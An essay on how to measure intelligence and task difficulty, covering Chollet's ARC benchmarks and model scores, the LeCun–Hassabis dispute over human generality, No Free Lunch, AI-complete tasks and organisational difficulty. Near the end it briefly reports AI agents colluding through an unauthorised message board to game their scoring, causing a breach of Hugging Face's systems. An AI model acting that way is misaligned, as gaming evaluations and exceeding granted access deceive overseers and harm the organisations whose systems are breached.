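To rate a system as a whole, Chollet averages its efficiency over a chosen set of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks we value more, so the rating depends on which tasks are chosen. Of the items in finding cost, the formula counts data and built-in knowledge but not the computing needed to use them. A system that takes a year to learn from ten examples therefore scores the same as one that takes a second. Chollet suggests that others could add computation, time, energy or risk, and he doesn't claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure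 of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of it.

### Puzzles that are easy for people

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. He therefore designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, to try to control each quantity in the formula. The test contains 1,000 puzzles. Each shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Examples include completing a symmetrical pattern and extending a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. The solver must choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right.

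To control for priors, the puzzles rely only on knowledge that Chollet thinks people have at birth or soon after, such as that objects hold together and that small numbers can be added. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Experience consists of a few examples per puzzle, plus 400 training puzzles that a person doesn't need. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't build the answers into their systems. He mostly avoided using a program to generate the puzzles, because developers might reverse-engineer it.

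The puzzles are meant to be easy for untrained people, so that a machine that fails them can't be failing for lack of specialist knowledge or years of practice. But Chollet's early evidence that people could solve them was thin. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and he reported that people could solve most of them on the first try.

ARC uses people to decide which tasks belong in the test and what knowledge it is fair to assume. It doesn't rate difficulty by human effort, which would make these puzzles count as easy. Chollet defends using people to choose the tasks by pointing out that no learner beats every other across all logically possible problems, so any measure needs a chosen set. He thinks tasks that matter to people are the only set we can meaningfully assess for now, even though human intelligence is itself specialised.

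He also planned to estimate each puzzle's generalisation difficulty from how well people did on it, which would again make human performance the measure of difficulty. He intended to compare these estimates with approximations of his formal measure, and wrote that a lack of correlation would be evidence against the formula.

### Very small networks

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to make progress on ARC. In 2025 several groups made progress using networks thousands of times smaller than the leading language models and trained only on small sets of puzzles.

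Guan Wang and colleagues' Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters. Its two small networks pass information back and forth, one updating more often than the other, a design based on ideas about the brain. The model goes over its answer up to 16 times. Wang and colleagues reported a score of about 40% on ARC-AGI-1. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) says this result challenged the belief that reasoning requires massive scale.

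ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded to run competitions on the puzzles, retested the model on hidden ones. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. ARC Prize also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The two-speed design raised the score only from 35.7% to 39%. Training the model to correct its own answer over several rounds instead of one raised it from 19% to 39%.

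The team found that training on other puzzles helped little. Most of the network's performance came from what it had memorised about the test puzzles. It could memorise this without seeing the hidden answers because its training included each test puzzle's example grids and hundreds of altered copies, such as ones with the grids rotated or the colours swapped.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design to a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. Its Tiny Recursive Model keeps a current answer and a scratchpad of working values. It updates the scratchpad six times, then the answer, and repeats this over many rounds. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading language model of the time. The paper won ARC Prize's first prize for papers in 2025.

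This network depends on its training in the same way. Each puzzle has an identifying label, and if the label is blank or wrong, the score falls to zero. Combining the votes of 1,000 attempts on altered copies of each puzzle raises the score by about 11 percentage points over a single attempt. The 45% score therefore comes from a network that has already trained on each puzzle's examples and combines many answers.

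Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC trains a new network of about 76,000 parameters on each puzzle, without using any other puzzles. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle's grids, a practical method related to searching for the shortest program. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a home graphics card.

Small systems have since improved greatly. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network that took a little over four hours on one powerful chip to train and produce its answers. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the grids, at a cost of $0.000035 a puzzle.

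| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (hidden puzzles) | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | 76% | 17% |
| AlexNot | none | – | 13% |

Most of these scores are for public puzzles, so they aren't strictly comparable with scores on hidden ones. Still, all three networks with scores on both sets did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, though it has the same format as the first set. The methods that worked on the first set worked poorly on harder rules.

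Purpose-built systems have nevertheless caught up on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The best system, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

### General models and ARC-AGI-3

General models have improved even faster. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had tested scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at $2.20 a puzzle. Less than a year later the leading models scored above 90%.

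ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, tests learning more directly. It consists of simple games without instructions, and the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring formula for each level:

score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and a machine needs 20, the machine scores 25%. If the machine needs 100, it scores 1%. The number of actions serves as the measure of experience in Chollet's formula, so a system can't make up for slow learning by trying everything. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players. People had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%.

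By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. The table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to late November, with standard-setting scores from Faisal.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, highest | ARC-AGI-3, standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

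Under the standard settings, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Under the settings that produced GPT-6.2's perfect score, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official set-up had held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had settled a long-standing conjecture in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on these games. It scored 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved. A low score on a test of learning may therefore mean only that the test set-up repeatedly erases the learner's memory.

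GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that machines can learn such games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with the median player among those who completed each level. The players came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. With its reasoning preserved, the model used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

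The model needed less experience with each game than the typical player, but far more energy and money. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, which is about $139 a game if it covered all 135 games, and more if it covered fewer. ARC Prize paid a person about $12.78 to attempt a game, and estimates that the energy a person's brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

### A narrow answer to a test of generality

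Chollet predicted in 2019 that a program that could solve ARC puzzles at human level could also learn a wide range of other tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the hopes researchers once had for chess. He also warned that the puzzles might have shortcuts, and planned public competitions partly to find them.

The small networks are good evidence that he was right to worry. Cognizant's network solves 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but it learned only from coloured grids and works only on them. A high score on the test therefore doesn't require general ability. Taking that score as a sign that a system could soon learn office work would repeat Hofstadter's mistake about chess.

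This shows that the test fails as a measure of generality, but it is a weaker objection to the definition. A network that has little built-in knowledge and learns a puzzle from three examples is an efficient learner across ARC puzzles, but its average efficiency would fall sharply if the set of tasks also included translation and cooking. AlexNot has been adapted to recover equations from noisy measurements, which is a start on broadening the set.

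Even within ARC, some of a system's efficiency comes from its developers. Cognizant's researchers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into their network, and used altered copies of the puzzles because they knew which changes leave a rule intact. The 2025 competition winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet had chosen puzzles that he thought would be hard to produce artificially, so that developers could not increase a system's skill just by adding data.

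Chollet argues that specialised solutions measure the wrong intelligence, because a truly general system shouldn't need people to prepare it for a task that ordinary people can do without help. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with human-written software to help it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In a later exchange about OpenAI's settings, Chollet ruled out software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* likewise lists purpose-built competition systems separately from general models.

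This rule excludes success like a chess engine's, but it doesn't solve the problem of prior knowledge in general models. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test to assess systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models have trained on a large part of the internet, including descriptions of many games and puzzles. His formula would count whatever part of this helps with ARC-AGI-3, but nobody knows how large that part is. The action counts show that GPT-6 Astra needs little experience in a new game, but not whether it would beat a person on the full formula, which includes priors.

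Doing well on one version of ARC-AGI has not reliably meant doing well on the next. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling scored 2.6%. Some of this gap may come from the settings, but if both versions measured the same general ability to learn, we would expect two models with such similar scores on one to be much closer on the other.

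ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. It says the series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and it replaces each version as machines catch up. This helps reveal the machines' weaknesses, but, as with CAPTCHAs, a test's difficulty then depends on when its designers wrote it.

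The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will test whether systems can create new ideas. Most people don't find that easy, so ARC Prize may have to give up using puzzles that an ordinary person can solve without training, which is what made the first ones a fair comparison.

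## Whether human intelligence is general

ARC Prize uses people as the standard for its puzzles because people can pick up many unfamiliar tasks without training. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence only seems general to humans. In *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck (15 December 2025), he called human intelligence highly specialised and rejected the concept of general intelligence. If he is right, people are an odd standard for the breadth of a machine's abilities, and how hard they find a task may depend more on their own abilities than on the task.

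LeCun gave chess as an example. "We suck at it," he said, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. He blamed how slowly people explore the tree of possible moves and how little of it they can remember. The experiments with slowed-down engines support him on speed. Stockfish had to examine roughly 100,000 positions per move to match Kasparov, which would take a person 28 hours at one second per position, so Kasparov can't have been playing that way.

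### Good by human standards

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They say that people in general are bad at chess and that it is no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better. Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and hippke put Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 on modern hardware. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but taken at face value, these imply that Carlsen would score about 5 points in 100 games against Stockfish 8, counting a draw as half a point.

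Goldfeder and colleagues say that those who call people general reason in a circle, by listing what people can do, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, calling the list general, and concluding that people are general. Others say that humanity is general because people can specialise in anything, from medicine to plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people specialise well only in the kinds of task that evolution prepared them for. Some animals do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

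Losing to a program shows that Carlsen's ability is limited, but not that it is narrow. On Hernández-Orallo's measure, a system is perfectly general if it can do every task up to a modest level of difficulty and none beyond it. To show that people are specialists, we also have to show that they fail at some easy tasks while succeeding at harder ones, and whether they do depends on how we rate the difficulty of the tasks.

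If we rate tasks by human effort, people come out as general almost by definition, because they usually succeed at what takes them little effort and often fail at what takes a lot. The result is different if we rate tasks by how many operations a computer needs. In three minutes, about the time Deep Blue had for a move, a 486 would execute about 13 billion instructions, enough to choose a move at Kasparov's level. The smallest version of YOLO26 uses 5.4 billion operations to box the cats in a picture, and a ten-digit multiplication takes one or two instructions. On this scale, the chess move and the picture are about equally hard, and the multiplication is billions of times easier. Yet almost any adult can box the cats in seconds, hardly anyone can find the chess move, and the multiplication takes five minutes with a pencil. Human ability is therefore uneven on this scale, as a specialist's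 would be, at least if we leave out the work of finding the programs.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a company that announces a human-level AI. A customer finds that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and the company explains that most people can't either. He also lists tasks that narrow programs had already done but that he thinks no unaided person could learn, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing or telling from a picture of the back of someone's eye whether they smoke.

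An example from Chollet is more useful for judging difficulty. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points. When researchers ask for the longest route instead, people do worse than a very simple rule of always choosing the farthest point. A program that compares every possible route needs only one change, to keep the longest instead of the shortest. The two tasks are equally hard for that program, so the extra difficulty comes from the people.

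### More rules than a brain can hold

LeCun argued in 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, that such examples show only a small part of how specialised people are. He pointed out that about a million nerve fibres lead out of each eye, and supposed for simplicity that each is either on or off. A rule for recognising something assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of signals. With n fibres there are 2^n patterns, and each can be assigned either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) possible rules.

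| Fibres | Patterns | Possible yes-or-no rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

Some rules can't fit in a brain, even with far fewer than a million fibres. Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses and each can store ten bits. It then has at most 2^(10^15) states, so it can't hold more than that many different rules. Just 50 fibres give 2^50 patterns, or about 1.13 × 10^15, so there are at least 2^(1.13 × 10^15) possible rules, which is more than the number of brain states.

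The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to machines. A complete list of answers for 300 fibres would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No physical system could be general in this sense, so the argument doesn't show that people are more specialised than a language model or even a chess engine.

Hardly any of these rules would be worth learning, either. Almost all of them assign answers without any pattern, so the only way to describe one is to list every answer. LeCun thinks some of what looks patternless may have a structure that people can't perceive. He compares this to how we describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the movements of its molecules as heat. Counting rules can't show whether such structure exists.

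LeCun also imagined a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed, random way. All the information still arrives, but signals from neighbouring points now reach distant parts of the visual cortex, where most connections are short. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The shuffled pictures would be exactly as hard as the originals for a program with no built-in assumption about which points are neighbours. Nobody has done the operation, but if LeCun is right, vision is easy for people partly because their brains are built to process spatially arranged input.

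### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis agreed with LeCun that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general" because in principle their design lets them learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

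Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but think it would make little difference if they were.

Chess shows how large that difference between principle and practice can be. With enough paper, a person could carry out Stockfish's instructions by hand and play at Kasparov's level without understanding chess. But Moravec estimated that people can carry out less than one instruction per second, so the 13 billion instructions for one move would take more than 400 years. Yampolskiy suggests that people can't learn a task if learning it would take more than 120 years, a very generous human lifespan.

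Hassabis's standard is also easy for machines to meet. A 486 with unlimited memory could run any program, including any learning program, so it would be as general as a brain in this sense. What Kasparov and Deep Blue could do with unlimited resources doesn't help explain why Kasparov could learn to cook and Deep Blue couldn't.

His better reply is that it is amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People also built Stockfish, which beats them at chess, by working out a method of play that their own brains can't carry out, though its strength is evidence against human generality if we look only at who wins. Whether we count such tools as part of human ability depends on the purpose of the comparison, as it did for the office worker with a computer.

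The two sides therefore disagree less about brains than about what "general" means. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that the word is meaningless until we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, the standard of success and the resources allowed. Suppose a test consists of drawing boxes around cats in pictures and multiplying ten-digit numbers, the pass mark is 90%, and a person gets every answer right given enough time. If each task is limited to one minute, which is too short for the multiplications, the person passes when nine tasks in ten are pictures but fails badly when nine in ten are multiplications. With ten minutes per task, the person passes both versions.

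### Universal intelligence

Universal intelligence has a definition of this kind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and reduced them to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. They then added up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

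universal intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and is always between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1/1,024 the weight of one that takes 10.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can only choose "up" or "down", and it gets a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. If this game takes 100 bits to describe and chess takes 3,000, the game's weight in their measure of universal intelligence is about 10^873 times that of chess. A simple learner that keeps statistics on its last two actions will soon learn to alternate. If Deep Blue earns no reward in this game, its universal intelligence is very low, even if it plays chess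 perfectly.

Legg and Hutter left open whether people would score highly on their measure, a question they thought experiments should settle. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is set up to process signals from human senses, and they thought some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind. As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate the score exactly.

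They weighted environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 as the next one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The weights have a large effect, and they depend on the programming language used to describe the environments. If a change of language makes one environment's description ten bits longer, that environment's weight falls by a factor of about a thousand.

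The weights also don't measure how hard the environments are. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex world in which every action earns the full reward, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds perfectly. They would call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. This definition is close to Levin's measure but leaves out running time.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues reject universal intelligence as a goal because they think no finite system could do well at so many tasks. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s.

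Three pictures, each labeled yes or no, illustrate the version for learning from examples. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. A learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. If both are yes, a learner that guesses the pattern will continue is right in one of the two remaining labelings, and a learner that guesses it will break is right in the other. The same happens with the other three pairs of labels, so each learner is right in four labelings out of eight. With any number of pictures and any method of learning, accuracy on the unseen pictures, averaged over all possible labelings, is exactly 50%.

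This assumes that every world is equally likely. Suppose instead that worlds with three matching labels are three times as likely as each of the others. After seeing two yeses, the learner that predicts the pattern will continue is right 75% of the time, and the one that predicts it will break is right 25% of the time. Legg and Hutter similarly give more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to their measure. They also describe an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score, although no computer could run it.

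The theorem supports specialisation in practice only if useful tasks differ so much that a learner well suited to one is badly suited to the next. The theorem can't establish this, because it is about all possible tasks, not just useful ones. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each gets almost none. That holds only if the tasks have nothing in common. There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to multiply, for example, but one short method learned at school works for all of them.

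Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, tested how far real data are from the theorem's assumption. Random labels are almost impossible to compress. The chance that a program could save 100 bits in describing 1,000 random yes-or-no labels is at most 2^(−99), or about one in 10^30. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to greatly compress the labels of pictures and of many kinds of table. This suggests that real problems are far more regular than the theorem assumes.

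Goldblum and colleagues also found that very different problems share some of this regularity. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one number per pixel, and gave these images to networks designed for photographs. Neighbouring pixels in such an image are unrelated, much as in LeCun's shuffled optic nerve. The networks still learned to predict the labels well, and the researchers could explain nearly all of this by the networks' general preference for simple rules. A learner built for one kind of data can therefore be useful on a very different kind, though the result doesn't show that a child with a shuffled nerve would see normally, or that these networks were the best choice for tables.

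Language models are similarly biased toward simplicity. When Goldblum and colleagues gave GPT-3 number sequences produced by formulas of different lengths, the probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula got longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings were more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones.

Choosing a suitable learner for each problem can also be automated. Goldblum and colleagues considered a program that tries 100 million models on the same 20,000 test cases and keeps the best. They calculated that, with more than 99% probability, that model's error rate on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on the test cases. The combined program is a single learner that adapts to the problem.

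This is a convincing reply to the use of the theorem, but specialists can still have an advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. They doubt that one AI could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry as well as two specialists could. They add that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for its capacity. Chess fits their view, since engines play far better than language models at a tiny fraction of the cost. ARC-AGI-2 fits it less well, because GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, outscored the best purpose-built system there, though Astra was not cheap to develop.

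Goldfeder and colleagues also point to large models that send each query to a specialised part of the network, which they see as a concession to specialisation. But such a model is still one system that can do many different tasks without being rebuilt, and the brain has specialised parts too.

### What this means for judging difficulty

If people are specialists, the effort a task takes them depends on both how much computation it requires and how well it suits a human brain. We can separate these factors when comparing the search for the shortest route with the search for the longest. The same program can find either by checking every route, so if people find one harder, the difference reflects how well each task suits their brains. For most tasks we can't separate the factors so neatly. A task that takes people years to master may require a lot of computation or may just be a poor match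 for their brains.

It also becomes less surprising that a small program can beat everyone at something. We should expect more cases like this, including tasks that nobody has thought of giving to a machine because no person can do them. Telling whether someone smokes from a picture of their eye was once such a task.

Human effort can still help in judging difficulty, even though human intelligence is specialised. Mazes that took people longer also took Wang and colleagues' models longer, although people and models differed in whether mazes or arithmetic took more time. Longer versions of a task can be harder for both people and machines, even when the task suits people badly.

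Carlsen's defeat is evidence only about chess. A person's skill at translation or nursing could also be specialised, in the sense of being a product of human brains and human lives, and still take an enormous amount of computation to match, even with the right program. Human intelligence can also be specialised in this sense and still be broad. People can learn far more of the tasks they care about than Deep Blue could, even if both can learn almost none of the 2^(2^1,000,000) rules in LeCun's argument.

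### Measuring how fast a system adapts

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of artificial general intelligence. A system with this kind of intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would judge the system by how quickly it learns new skills instead of by a list of skills it already has. They say their definition is closest to Chollet's, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to his view that researchers should measure progress against people.

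Under this definition, a system would get credit for learning unfamiliar tasks without having to be good at everything in advance. It would still have to outperform people. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open which tasks count as useful, but suggest that they could be chosen by economic value or social agreement. Until someone makes that choice, two researchers could test the same system on different tasks and disagree about how adaptable it is.

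Measuring only the speed of learning would also give credit for built-in skill, which Chollet's formula was meant to prevent. A calculator with multiplication built in would get the best possible score for learning to multiply. Speed also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change the result. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra did better than the median player measured by actions, but far worse measured by money spent.

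Goldfeder and colleagues expect adaptable systems to rely on models of the world that predict the results of actions, and they doubt that language models can become adaptable. They argue that a model accumulates errors when it writes one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 0.999^10,000 chance of being right, or about 0.005%. The research mathematics that language models produced later in 2026 counts against this calculation, which assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. METR had already found that newer models were much better at changing their approach when something didn't work.

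## Tasks that seem to need general ability

Some tasks may need general intelligence, even though champion-level chess turned out not to. A chess engine needs only the position on the board, while someone who answers a company's letters may need to know some law, what the sales team promised last week and when to apologise. Nobody has found a narrow program for that kind of work. If every person or machine that can do a task can also do many others, it may be reasonable to judge the task's difficulty by the general ability it takes.

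### AI-complete tasks

Researchers informally call tasks that seem to need general ability "AI-complete". Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with NP-complete problems, and it was in use by 1987. A fast program can convert any NP-complete problem into any other, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Erik Mueller claimed in his 1987 dissertation that, similarly, whoever solved one AI-complete problem could solve the rest. Someone who calls a task AI-complete is therefore claiming that no narrow program can do it and that a machine that could do it could also do everything else researchers want from AI.

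Roman Yampolskiy proposed a formal definition of AI-complete problems in 2012. A problem is AI-complete if a person can solve it and a fast program can convert every other AI problem into it. He suggested that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is AI-complete. The conversion is easy, at least for tasks that people can do in writing, because the judge can ask the machine to translate a poem or find the flaw in a contract. Multiplication doesn't qualify, since nobody knows how to convert a task like translating a poem into multiplication. Answering email arguably does qualify, because people can ask for anything in an email.

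For most tasks that researchers have called AI-complete, nobody has shown such a conversion. Researchers have given computer vision, translation and driving that label mostly because they could see how much knowledge the hard cases required. For example, to translate "She poured water from the carafe into the glass until it was full" into French, a translator has to decide whether "it" is the carafe, which is feminine in French, or the glass, which is masculine. The translator has to know that pouring fills the glass and empties the carafe, because if the last word were "empty", "it" would be the carafe. A translator may be given sentences on any subject, and so seems to need knowledge of all of them.

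In 1954 a program translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, and its makers expected machine translation to be solved within a few years. It took about six decades, until neural networks that could only translate became good enough for everyday use in the 2010s. Language models later learned to translate along with much else. Specialised systems also succeeded at vision, at least for recognising objects. YOLO26 can find a cat or a bus but can't hold a conversation, and Waymo's system can drive a car but can't do other tasks.

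The label failed for translation partly because it rests on the hardest cases. Most sentences are much easier to translate than the one about the carafe, and a translator that gets the rare hard ones wrong is still useful. The label also failed because a system could have broad knowledge and still produce only translations. Sotala (2020) counts even superintelligent translation as a bounded service, though it would take a detailed understanding of engineering, history and science.

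These programs may do only restricted versions of the tasks, and translating a novel perfectly may still be AI-complete. The expert systems of the 1980s, which followed rules taken from human specialists, handled restricted versions of several such tasks and failed when something unexpected came up. But if we call every success a restricted version, no evidence could ever count against calling a task AI-complete.

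Better evidence for using general ability as a measure of difficulty is which systems succeeded first. Language models were the first machines to hold a sensible conversation on almost any subject, and they also produced the recent breakthroughs in research mathematics. This evidence is modest, because someone could still develop a narrow program for some of this work. Until then, the only figure we have for the difficulty of such a task is the resources needed to run a general system on it.

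### Work that is hard to specify

Engineers usually build a narrow program by choosing which kinds of solution to consider, writing down an objective and having a computer find the solution that best meets it. In chess, the rules define the legal moves and the objective is to win. Much office work can't be specified this way. The manager may not know exactly what she wants, some of the information is known only to other people, and it may take a year to tell whether the work was good. Without a quick check of success, a program can't improve through practice as a chess program does. General models have also been weakest at this kind of work. For example, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

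In 2025, when the best AI systems had time horizons of about an hour, Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour. One of its researchers had received an email about a possible job, and an AI system would not have known whether he was interested or when he was free to talk. Another email followed up on a conversation about a project, and the system would not have known what was said. Without this information, the systems could write a plausible reply to either email but not the right one.

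Some of this is easy to fix, for example by letting the system read a calendar, but recording every conversation in an office would raise serious privacy and security problems. The tasks are also bundled together, since answering the email about the job involves deciding whether one wants it. Epoch AI warns against assuming that a machine that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. We could in principle split all work into such tasks, but each would depend on what had happened in the others.

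However, a system can lack context without lacking ability. A brilliant assistant who started this morning couldn't answer the email about the job either. Much of the difficulty goes away when the system gets the information, and by 2026 personal AI agents were booking flights and sending emails for their users. General ability does seem necessary for noticing that information is missing, working out who would know it and judging whether it is worth asking. A narrow program for this is hard to write because the missing information changes from one email to the next.

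### Technical and organisational difficulty

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of difficulty that the email example mixes together. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has a clear goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to get these from other people or from sources that may conflict.

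Their main example is an employee in a personnel department who has to determine the official start dates of a group of workers after a merger. The calculation may be trivial. But the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the company that administers benefits and some former employees. Some of these sources may disagree, some information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to ask first. The two kinds of difficulty can vary independently:

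| | Technically easy | Technically hard |
|---|---|---|
| Organisationally easy | Calculating current stock from a company's records system | Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification |
| Organisationally hard | Determining start dates after a merger | Designing a clinical trial for a new drug |

AI benchmarks mostly cover the top row. Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks from their descriptions. Only 118 (23%) were described as having any of six organisational features, such as divided authority or conflicting interests, and about half of those had just one. Only four benchmarks required knowledge held by colleagues. The share described as having at least one feature has risen, from 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. But even in some tests based on real professional work, the AI system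 receives all the materials and works alone.

This shows what the tests leave out, not how badly AI systems would do at it. τ²-bench, a customer service test that Barres also worked on, provides a little direct evidence. Agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to guide a customer through a solution than when they could act alone. On the other hand, in July 2026 around 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game their scoring, which led to a breach of the AI company Hugging Face's systems. AI agents can evidently organise themselves, but that isn't the same as fitting into a human organisation and respecting its rules.

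Organisational difficulty also complicates the use of human intelligence as a measure. Collecting the start dates might take someone a week, nearly all of it spent waiting for replies, while the calculation takes a minute. A tester who supplies all the documents to make the test fair removes most of what made the job take a week.

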